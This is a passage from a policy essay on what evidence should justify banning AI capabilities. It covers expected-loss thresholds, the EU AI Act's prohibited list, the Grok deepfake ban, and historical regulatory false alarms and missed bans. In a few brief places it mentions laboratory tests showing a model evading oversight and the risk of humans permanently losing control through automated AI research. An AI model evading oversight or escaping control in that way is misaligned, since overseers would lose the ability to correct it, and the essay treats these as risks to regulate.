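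Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but critics with no product to sell see some of the same problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would catch this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and his co-authors also worry about an "overhang", in which companies discover better methods during a pause and then use them all at once when it ends. An overhang is a problem for any provisional listing because the danger after the ban could be greater than the danger the regulator assessed. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party runs it, since the time gained could outweigh faster progress later.

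Rapid recent progress makes it hard to decide where to put a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, models would reach a limit set 0.1 below the current loss in less than eight months, rather than the more than four years it would have taken at the old rate.

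Perplexity seems more useful for deciding when to investigate than when to ban. It tracks general ability, while the proof threshold requires an estimate of how likely a particular harm is and how bad it would be. For the capability of speeding up AI research, Kaplan's measure of that speedup is closer to what a regulator would need.

### When nobody knows the probability

Critics can object that p is often a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint, calling published probabilities of AI catastrophe personal judgements. Putting a guess into a formula doesn't make it more reliable, and an official who wants a ban can choose a value of p that supports it.

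However, a regulator only needs to know which of three ranges p falls in. In the provisional listing example, immediate permission has the lowest expected loss if p is below about 0.2%, a one-year ban with testing does if p is between about 0.2% and 7.5%, and a permanent ban does if p is above about 7.5%. Two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of thirty could therefore support the same decision. This is probably the best practical argument for provisional listing, but it won't satisfy everyone, because some informed people put the risk from advanced AI well outside the middle range.

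Refusing to estimate p does not avoid the problem either. A legislator who accepts that a disaster would be a hundred times worse than a mistaken ban, and still votes to permit the capability, is acting as if p were below about 1%. Stating the estimate and the reasons for it is better, because others can then challenge them. It is harder to say how anyone could estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

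When people cannot assign probabilities, Sunstein is willing to consider the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But he would confine it to cases where the worst outcome is grave and can be avoided without giving up too much. Without those limits, maximin would justify giving up almost anything to avoid a remote danger.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating p as fixed. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. He is right that p can change, but a regulator still has to estimate it for the developers that exist, including the careless ones. His point mainly supports conditional bans, since a developer that can lower p through its own work should have a way to earn permission.

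### When the losses or benefits are enormous

If L is large enough, the threshold falls almost to zero. If B is 10 and L is 10 billion, a one in a billion chance of harm is enough for a ban, and nobody can show that a speculative danger is less likely than that. In a related puzzle that philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger demands your wallet and threatens an unimaginably large harm if you refuse. The harm is so large that you seem to have reason to hand over the wallet, even though the chance that he is telling the truth is tiny.

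The usual remedy is to require a minimum standard of evidence however large the possible loss, as the Pfizer judgment did by excluding purely hypothetical risks. A regulator could require some evidence for each main step on the path to disaster before it considers L. The formula has no such minimum, but adding one is sensible because the decision would otherwise rest on invented numbers. For automated AI research, the question would then again be whether the later steps have enough evidence behind them to count.

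The benefits of AI may also be enormous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. On the generous assumption that advanced AI would save half of them, a permanent ban would allow as many deaths in about 270 years as a disaster that killed all 8 billion people alive, even before counting AI's other benefits. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, so the comparison is not that simple, but a permanent ban could be a catastrophic mistake too.

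A short ban looks much better. On the same assumptions, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million deaths, about 0.4% of 8 billion people, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If nobody improved the safeguards during that year, the deaths would bring no reduction in risk. Amodei, despite his hopes for medicine, wants to slow AI progress so that risk prevention can keep up.

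A ban in one country may also remove only part of the danger. If developers elsewhere continue and the ban prevents only a fifth of the expected loss, L should be a fifth as large. With B at 10 and L at 1,000, the threshold then rises from about 1% to nearly 5%. A country acting alone would therefore need stronger evidence than one whose main rivals had agreed to the same ban.

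## What evidence has moved the European Union's list

The EU's prohibited list began with eight bans in the 2024 AI Act, and legislators added one on sexual images in 2026. The original bans rest mainly on values, and the new one followed a public scandal. Legislators did not base either law on an estimated probability of harm weighed against the benefits a ban would remove. The European Commission has published its own test for future additions, and some of the original bans might have failed it.

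### The original eight bans

In 2021 the Commission proposed banning four practices: manipulation by subliminal techniques, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and some live face recognition by police. García Majado's *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* traces the Act's other four bans to amendments from the European Parliament. Those bans cover face scraping, emotion recognition, predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime, and using biometric data to sort people by traits such as religion.

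In the preamble, legislators justified the list by calling the practices on it "particularly harmful and abusive" and contrary to values such as dignity, equality and democracy. García Majado describes this as a presumption that nobody can rebut, so a company can't escape the ban on social scoring by proving that its scheme did good. This judgement doesn't depend on measured harm. But legislators also made factual claims about particular practices, and some had much better support than others.

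The ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools has the most science behind it. Legislators pointed out that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, which makes the software unreliable. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed about 1,000 studies and found that angry people scowl less than a third of the time. This is good evidence that the software works badly, but it doesn't show that anyone has been harmed. Legislators claimed only that it "could lead to" unfavourable treatment, especially where an employer or school holds power over people. The unreliability argument would also weaken if the software improved, and it is hard to reconcile with the exception for medical and safety uses, where a wrong reading might matter more.

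Clearview AI, an American company, had already scraped billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a search engine for faces. In 2022, the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million. Regulators had therefore established that the practice existed and was unlawful, but nobody had measured how it affected the people in the database, most of whom never knew they were in it. Legislators objected that face scraping adds to a feeling of mass surveillance and can lead to gross violations of rights.

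Social scoring had the least direct evidence. People usually illustrated the danger with China's social credit system, which was in practice a mix of blacklists and local trials, and no EU country had a comparable national scheme. In the Netherlands, the tax authority had wrongly accused more than 20,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal three months before the Commission made its proposal. The case shows how badly an official score can hurt people, but lawyers could argue about whether the ban would have stopped the Dutch software, because the ban covers only scores that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to what someone did.

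Evidence also doesn't explain where legislators drew the boundaries of the bans. García Majado points out that their reasons for banning emotion recognition at work apply equally to border control and policing, where the imbalance of power is greater. Parliament tried and failed to ban it there too. Parliament also wanted a much wider ban on crime prediction, but several governments already used such tools, and the final text bans only predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits.

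### The Commission's test for a new ban

The AI Act requires the Commission to review the prohibited list every year but doesn't set out criteria for adding to it. Officials inferred some from the purpose of the law. In the first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published on 20 May 2026, they wrote that a change may be warranted when "substantial evidence" suggests that the current bans do not adequately address an especially harmful and abusive practice. At least two conditions must both hold:

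- A new or emerging AI practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and the current list does not cover it.
- Other EU laws leave a gap that makes a change to the list necessary.

The Commission does not define "substantial evidence", and nothing suggests that it borrowed the phrase's meaning from American law. The conditions also leave out the benefits that a ban would remove. The Act has explicit and more precise criteria for its high-risk list, which is less drastic than the prohibited list. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it is at least as risky as those already there, considering both the severity and the probability of harm.

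A ban on face scraping could have failed the requirement that existing law leave a gap, since authorities were already fining Clearview under privacy law. The Commission accepts that another law may apply and still be inadequate, so it might have reached the same result with more argument. A ban on emotion recognition at work would have been harder to justify, because Parliament had no evidence that the ordinary duties for high-risk systems would fail to protect employees.

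### Asking governments and the public

The Commission first consulted the member states. At a meeting in May 2025, most of the national representatives present saw no need to change the list, and nine governments confirmed this in writing. The bans had applied for just over three months, and authorities could not enforce them until August 2026. Governments said they had little concrete data, so their answers are better read as a sign of inexperience than as a finding that the list was complete.

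A public consultation that summer, mainly about the high-risk rules, drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans. The Commission reported that a significant number considered the list sufficient, but it counted everyone who skipped the question in that group. The consultation was useful for collecting ideas, but it can't show how much support there was for the existing list.

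### The 3,791 incidents

The Commission then looked for evidence of actual harm. It relied mainly on the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The database uses AI to collect reports, mostly from the news media, and held 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025.

Officials sorted these incidents into six groups. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. About 10% concerned products like medical devices and self-driving cars, which have their own safety rules. Some involved unlabelled deepfakes, which the Act's transparency rules address. Officials looked more closely at about 30%, or some 1,100 incidents, and roughly two-thirds of those involved either an existing ban or a practice that might deserve one. The Commission gave only approximate proportions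 because many of the database's summaries were too short to classify reliably.

The Commission excluded the remaining group, hypothetical incidents, which were reports of a risk that had not yet harmed anyone. It said its analysis also covered damage that was "reasonably likely to occur", so it might have included a near miss but would not have included a warning. The OECD's database covers both incidents and hazards, and the Commission in effect kept the incidents and discarded most of the hazards.

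This is close to requiring demonstrated harm, which is surprising because the Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle did not make officials wait for proof. The requirement for injury comes from how officials searched for evidence. The review's two conditions do not require past injury, since a practice can undermine a right before it hurts anyone.

### What the Commission turned down or put off

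One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure or databases. The European Commission thought existing laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently and marked the idea for monitoring. This is reasonable for dedicated hacking tools, because a 2013 directive already makes it a crime to sell software designed mainly for cyberattacks. It doesn't address a general model that turns out to be good at hacking, but neither did the proposed ban, which was limited to systems intended for that purpose.

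Several respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration, but the Commission declined for now, citing a "lack of empirical evidence" that the high-risk rules would not protect people's rights. Those rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody could have produced that evidence. The Fifth Circuit demanded similar evidence from the EPA in the asbestos case, but the EPA could at least estimate what a warning label would achieve. The Commission could have asked how accurate the software is on frightened travellers from many cultures, which researchers can test before the rules apply.

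Companion chatbots, and chatbots that offer emotional support or therapy, came up repeatedly. The Commission replied that the most harmful might already break the bans on manipulation and exploitation, that some count as medical devices, and that it would collect more evidence about the rest. In October 2024, an American mother had sued the maker of one companion chatbot over her son's suicide. The dispute was about whether the chatbot caused his death, and a European regulator would have had the same difficulty separating a chatbot's influence from everything else in a teenager's life.

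The Commission identified only one potential gap in the list: AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Its legal reasoning was that the existing bans cover systems that manipulate or exploit people into harmful behaviour, and a system that makes a nude image from someone's photograph doesn't manipulate that person into doing anything.

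### What this method can and cannot detect

The method works well for harms that produce news stories. A reporter can find the victim of a fake nude, describe what happened and name the tool. Officials can then compare many such stories with the law to find what the law doesn't cover. The method is much weaker for slow or hidden harms, such as a hiring tool's bias against older applicants.

The review can't detect a disaster that hasn't happened. A well-argued warning about automated AI research would have gone into the hypothetical group, and so might a laboratory test showing that a model evades oversight. Much automated AI research may also fall outside the AI Act, which exempts research and development on AI systems before they reach the market. The capability's absence from the review is therefore not evidence that it is safe.

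The Commission plans to gather data from national authorities for its next assessment, due in 2026. That should help with slow harms, since authorities can inspect employers' records that journalists usually can't see. It will do little to help with unprecedented harms unless the Commission also changes its rule on hypothetical incidents.

### The Grok scandal

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added the ban on sexual images to the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* confirms that the original text did not include it. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025 to reduce paperwork and delay the high-risk rules. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) called the changes technical and had no impact assessment, the study of costs and benefits that usually accompanies a major EU proposal.

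Six weeks after the proposal, X users began using Grok to digitally undress people on a large scale. On 31 December, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot, shared a picture of himself in a bikini. According to The New York Times, Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and 14 times as many in the nine days after.

The estimates of how many images were sexual are reasonably reliable, although they measure something wider than nudity. The newspaper used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether each image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate based its figure for sexualised images of children on 101 such images in its sample. Sampling error alone would put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. But the centre counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised,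 and many users had asked Grok for bikinis.

### From scandal to law

Politicians responded within weeks. About 50 members of Parliament called for a ban on nudifying apps, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission was considering one, according to European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online*. The Spanish government proposed a ban in January in response to the Grok controversy, according to La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026).

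The Commission could also act under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and on 26 January it opened an investigation into X under that law (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, European Commission, 2026). Virkkunen later told four members of Parliament that existing legislation was enough to secure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. This was a serious objection to a ban, because the Commission's own test includes whether other laws leave a gap. However, the Digital Services Act mainly addresses what platforms do about illegal content and the risks of their services. A ban under the AI Act applies to the tool itself, including a small website that makes the image and leaves the user to spread it.

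In March, the Commission acknowledged that the AI Act did not prohibit even apps that generate child sexual abuse material, as The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026) reported. By then, France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia had threatened to block the whole package unless it included a ban, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, and the Council added one on 10 March.

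The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that Parliament adopted its own version on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators agreed a joint text on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Parliament recorded 174 abstentions in the final vote on 16 June. Both votes were on the whole package, including the delay to the high-risk rules, so the drop in support is weak evidence of what members thought of the ban. The law entered into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

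### The final wording

The Commission counts the ban as one item, but legislators wrote it as two. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), one item prohibits AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

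The preamble lists the intimate parts and excludes partly nude images that do not reveal them. Many of the bikini pictures that caused the outrage would therefore fall outside the ban, so the estimate of three million sexualised images overstates the harm the law addresses. Legislators had reason to keep the wording narrow, because a broader ban could have caught software that lets shoppers try on swimwear.

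Whether a general image generator is legal depends largely on its safeguards. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, argued in April for banning only systems without adequate safeguards, and the final text does much the same for products not intended to make such images. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the material. The word "demonstrably" suggests that a company will need test results, which looks like a burden of production, although a regulator seeking to fine the company still has to make its case.

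The ban on use applies only to someone who uses a system in order to make the prohibited material. It also doesn't cover a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photograph at home, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use, which leaves such cases to criminal law. Enforcement against companies may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

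The two items also rest on somewhat different evidence. Fake nudes of real people have identifiable victims, and legislators described lasting psychological harm and abuse at scale. The item on child abuse material also covers wholly synthetic images, which may depict no real person. Legislators argued that these images risk normalising and perpetuating sexual violence against children. That claim is about a hazard, and few people would want to wait for proof of it. Legislators cited the "widespread use" of these systems but gave no figures in the preamble for either item, although good estimates were available.

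### Did the review or the scandal cause the ban?

The Grok scandal moved the European Union's list. Spain named Grok as its reason for proposing the ban. Michael McNamara, one of the members of Parliament in charge of the file, told Euronews (2026) that people had perceived a gap in the law and saw the legislative package as an opportunity to address it. The Commission published its review 13 days after negotiators had agreed on the ban, although a footnote in the review still describes the package as under negotiation.

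More importantly, the review shows that evidence of the harm predated the Grok scandal. Its incident data ended in May 2025, seven months earlier, and already contained enough cases for officials to flag sexual deepfakes. Respondents to the consultation had raised the problem by July, but the Commission left it out of its November proposal. Nudifying software had been public since at least 2019, when the makers of DeepNude released the app and withdrew it within days. A regulator who required demonstrated harm could have had enough evidence years before the ban.

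So the standard of proof had little to do with the delay. Grok made a known harm much larger, in public, on a platform that politicians use. The timing was also lucky, because changing Article 5 takes full legislation and a suitable bill was already open. A capability whose harms are hidden or still to come would have neither advantage.

### Bans elsewhere

In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions. When announcing the law, the state's regulator cited a chatbot that had advised a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. Researchers had trained that chatbot to win approval from simulated users, so the example showed how such a system could go wrong but did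 not document harm to a patient.

Illinois thus acted on roughly the kind of evidence that the Commission set aside, in a field that the Commission chose to keep monitoring. The state also gave up a possible benefit, since a randomised trial published that March had found that a purpose-built therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression more than being on a waiting list did. Legislators could reasonably reply that one successful product is weak evidence about the others on sale, and that the state already bars unlicensed humans from practising therapy, without needing proof that each of them has caused harm.

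San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in 2019. City legislators said the technology's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". Supporters of such bans often cited a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police photographs of other people. Amazon objected that the testers had used a confidence setting of 80% rather than the 99% it recommended for police work. Even if Amazon was right, the city's other argument, about constant surveillance, would still apply, because more accurate software makes surveillance more effective.

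## How often early and late bans have been mistaken

People who want proof of harm before a ban tend to think mistaken bans are common and harmful, while people who would act on a hazard tend to think this of missed bans. The historical record should help test these views, but few researchers have tried to count either error, and the best-known count covers only mistaken alarms.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

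In 2001, the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published a volume of case studies called *Late lessons from early warnings*. In every case, governments had failed to act on a warning. The editors had also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched for examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, published in 2013.

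Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of works. They accepted a case only if a government had acted on the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. They relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, and then on journal articles.

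| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

All four false alarms were American. The government encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned, vaccinated 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, and held back approval for irradiating food to kill germs. Only the delay on food irradiation had the effect of a ban.

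Hansen and Tickner's count is too weak to support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They count a ban as mistaken only once there is good evidence that the banned thing is safe. For example, they class the ban on cyclamate, another sweetener, as unsettled. The United States banned it in 1969 after a study in rats. FDA scientists concluded in 1984 that it did not appear to cause cancer, and the EU allows it, but the American ban still stands. Hansen and Tickner's definition resembles a reversed burden of proof, so people who reject such a burden have little reason to accept the count.

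The "real" risks are open to dispute too. They include monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that American regulators consider generally safe. The review builds on an earlier journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that the article's criteria labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as a proven cause.

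Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real risks or false alarms, four (one in eight) were false alarms. If all 32 unsettled cases also turned out to be false alarms, the share would be 36 out of 64, or more than half. The cases were not a random sample, so neither figure is the error rate of precaution in general. The sample leaves out bans that nobody complained about, which makes false alarms look too common. It also leaves out products that companies abandoned before anyone could show they were safe, which makes false alarms look too rare.

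*Regulatorisch falsch positive Entscheidungen* (Greiner, 2023), a talk from Germany's federal institute for risk assessment, compares regulation to a medical test. Suppose officials flag 99% of real dangers and clear 80% of harmless things. If 80% of the things they assess are dangerous, about 5% of their bans will be mistaken. If only 10% are dangerous, about 65% will be. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the share of assessed things that are dangerous, so a rate measured on industrial chemicals might be badly wrong for AI.

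### The costs of waiting

One of the worst missed bans in the second volume was in Minamata, a factory town on the coast of southern Japan. In the spring of 1956, doctors began to see patients who staggered and slurred their words. By the end of August they had found 30 cases, including 11 deaths. According to the European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, university researchers reported that November that the victims had eaten contaminated fish from the bay, and that waste from the Chisso chemical factory was the likely source. Three months later, they recommended banning fishing or using food safety law to forbid sales of the fish.

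In September 1957, the health ministry told local officials that they could not use that law because there was "no clear evidence that all fish and all shellfish are poisoned". Another prefecture had already used it against poisonous shellfish in 1950 without knowing what the poison was. Chisso was a very important company, and trade ministry officials soon urged their colleagues not to restrict its waste water. In 1958, the factory redirected its waste to a river, which spread the poison, a mercury compound, along the coast. A similar factory in Niigata caused a second outbreak in 1965 that affected more than 1,500 people.

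The government accepted the cause in September 1968, four months after Chisso had stopped the process responsible. By 2011, it had recognised 2,273 patients, and tens of thousands of other people had symptoms of mercury poisoning. But Minamata supports acting on hazards less than it first appears to, because people had already died when the ministry refused to act. Even a rule that required demonstrated harm would have allowed a ban on selling the fish. The ministry's main fault was its absurd standard of proof, since a ban would have been sensible even if only some of the fish were poisonous.

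Leaded petrol is a better test because experts predicted the harm to the public decades before researchers measured it. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how the deaths of workers who made the lead additive led to a conference in Washington in May 1925, where several medical experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

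The committee spent seven months studying 252 people, including drivers and garage workers, and found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline. It warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not, and for the next 40 years the companies that profited from the additive funded all the studies of it. By 1973, American cars were emitting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. When refiners halved their use of lead between 1976 and 1980, the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Researchers have since linked even low levels of lead to lower intelligence in children.

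The suspension of sales was in effect a provisional ban that ended too early. Lead, like asbestos, does much of its damage slowly, so a seven-month study could not have shown it was safe. The committee understood this, but nobody made the further research it wanted a condition for selling.

### When precaution does the damage

Saccharin shows how a rigid rule can produce a mistaken ban. In 1977, a Canadian study found that large doses caused bladder cancer in rats. American law prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals, however small the risk to people, so the FDA proposed a ban. Many diabetics and dieters objected. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label, but Canada did ban food companies from using saccharin.

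Scientists later concluded that saccharin causes these tumours through a process that does not seem to matter in humans. The United States dropped the label in 2000, while Canada did not let saccharin back into food until 2014. Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody in 1977 could have known that the rat results were misleading. That is a fair defence of the officials, but a weaker defence of a law that treated one kind of animal evidence as conclusive. The American mistake also affected consumers much less than the Canadian one, because people could ignore a label.

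The swine flu programme did more harm. American officials started it because they feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic after a new strain infected soldiers at an army base and one of them died. They suspended the vaccinations after reports of a rare nerve disease, which affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The advisory committee never properly discussed this, partly because the head of the disease control agency wanted to act immediately.

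Critics of precaution also point to Japan, which shut down all its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that when fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more people died in very cold weather. A research brief on their work from the Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, attributes an estimated 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around the plant and projects 130 from radiation. If the researchers' results hold for the whole country, higher electricity prices probably killed more people within four years than the evacuation and radiation combined.

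This comparison doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake, since closing the other reactors could only prevent another accident, not undo the first. The right comparison is with the deaths that a second accident might have caused, weighted by its probability. Also, about nine-tenths of the deaths counted against the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. But the study is good evidence that a ban can kill people without anyone noticing. Death certificates don't list electricity prices as a cause, so only a statistical study could have detected these deaths.

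### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried the technique might create a new germ. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The pause had no legal force, but scientists appear to have respected it.

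The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments required stronger precautions, and the most dangerous ones remained off limits. Some experiments had to use bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines based on these rules.

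Most of the reassuring evidence came after the pause was lifted. In one set of tests, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. Officials relaxed the guidelines substantially from the late 1970s. So the decision to lift the pause rested mainly on confidence in the safeguards, and later evidence that the danger was small justified loosening them.

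Several things made this possible. The pause covered only particular experiments, so scientists could still do related work that might show how dangerous the paused experiments were. Researchers could test the steps they feared one at a time in sealed laboratories. A standing committee could change the guidelines without a new law. The people who had asked for the pause wanted to resume their work, and few companies yet had money at stake. The leaded petrol committee had none of the first three advantages, and the industry it was examining was impatient to sell.

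Nobody knows whether the pause prevented a disaster. The lack of one could mean that the precautions worked or that the fear was exaggerated, as James Watson, one of the letter's signatories, soon came to believe. Either way, a delay of seven months was a small loss. A pause on automated AI research would be harder to end well, partly because companies have far more money at stake.

### Italy's ChatGPT block

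At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models and did not check users' ages. Eleven days later, the authority published its conditions for lifting the block. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, establish a legal basis for doing so, let people object or have false information about them corrected or deleted, and ask users to confirm their age. Stronger age checks could follow later. OpenAI made changes, and Italians regained access on 28 April.

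These conditions were specific and had a deadline, which explains much of the speed. They also concerned things OpenAI could change in a few weeks, unlike a demand to prove that a model will never escape human control.

The legal case lasted much longer. In December 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI challenged the fine, and a Rome court suspended it in March 2025. The dispute is about whether OpenAI broke privacy law, so its outcome can't show whether the block prevented any harm.

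While the block was still in force, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. They compared over 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries.

A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a very different result. They used data on more than 36,000 people to compare Italy with Austria, France and Spain over four working days before and after the block. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were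 about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose.

One possible explanation is that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. But their result is weak evidence of how much harm a broader or longer ban would do, because programmers could still use GitHub's own AI assistant, and some Italians seem to have got around the block with software that hides a user's location. AI also does much more of a programmer's work today, so a similar block would probably do more harm.

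*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) describes another study, which used stock market values to argue that the block hurt Italian businesses. Share prices reflect what investors expect, including any fear that a ban will last or spread, so they are a poor measure of the work people lost in a month. In April 2023, a regulator trying to estimate the harm from the block would have had little evidence except the programming figure, which its authors later abandoned.

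### Face recognition bans that cities and states loosened

Some American bans on police face recognition did not last. New Orleans prohibited it in December 2020, but in July 2022, at a time when murders had risen sharply and the police were short of officers, the city council let police use it to investigate violent crimes. Virginia effectively stopped local police from using the technology in 2021, then allowed it a year later for specified purposes if the software had scored at least 98% for accuracy in a federal evaluation. San Francisco had to amend its ban within months because city employees' iPhones could unlock by recognising a face.

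Only Virginia's change responded directly to a concern about the technology's accuracy, and even that change did not show that the old law was wrong. In New Orleans, legislators had become more worried about crime, while the arguments about surveillance and false matches had not changed. San Francisco's problem was careless drafting. Because a reversal can reflect a change in the evidence, the politics or the wording, counting reversals would be a poor way to count mistaken bans. A ban's survival does not show that it was correct either, as the American ban on cyclamate illustrates.

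### What would settle the question

Both mistaken bans and missed bans have occurred, and either can kill people, but the record does not show which is more common. Missed bans are easier to find when the harm is traceable, because the product stays in use and victims accumulate, while a banned product leaves no record of safe use.

A better study would start with every product or practice that a regulator considered over some period, including those it permitted. Independent experts would judge what the evidence showed at the time and what it shows now, without knowing what the regulator decided. Countries that decided differently would show some of what would have happened otherwise, as Europe does for cyclamate. Researchers could already make a few such comparisons for AI. For example, they could track suicide attempts, waiting times and use of human therapists in Illinois, which restricts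 therapy by chatbot, and in similar states that don't.

Anyone comparing early and late bans would need to measure the size of each error as well as its frequency. Leaded petrol alone may have done more harm than dozens of needless warning labels. If a possible loss is large enough to lower the threshold of proof to a 1% chance of harm, a regulator could be right to ban a hundred capabilities even though 99 of them would have proved harmless. A sensible policy would then be expected to produce many false alarms, and judging whether the threshold was right would require comparing the losses from the bans with the loss from the disaster.

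## Whether a catastrophe that can happen only once can be proved in advance

Researchers could measure the damage from leaded petrol because people survived it and governments eventually removed the lead. A first-occurrence catastrophe is a disaster so large that the first one leaves little or no chance to learn from it and correct the mistake. For example, if automated AI research led to humans permanently losing control, there might be nobody left who could act on what had been learned.

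A strict rule requiring demonstrated harm can't prevent a catastrophe that can happen only once, because the first injury that would justify a listing is the catastrophe itself. The California bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 aimed to reduce catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist" (quoted in Druzin and colleagues). If Newsom's demand for "empirical evidence" meant evidence of injury, nobody could have met it for models that did not exist yet.

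A regulator can try to prove that a danger exists, as three justices in the Benzene case expected OSHA to do. But trustworthy evidence about an event that has never happened is hard to find.

### How little a clean record proves

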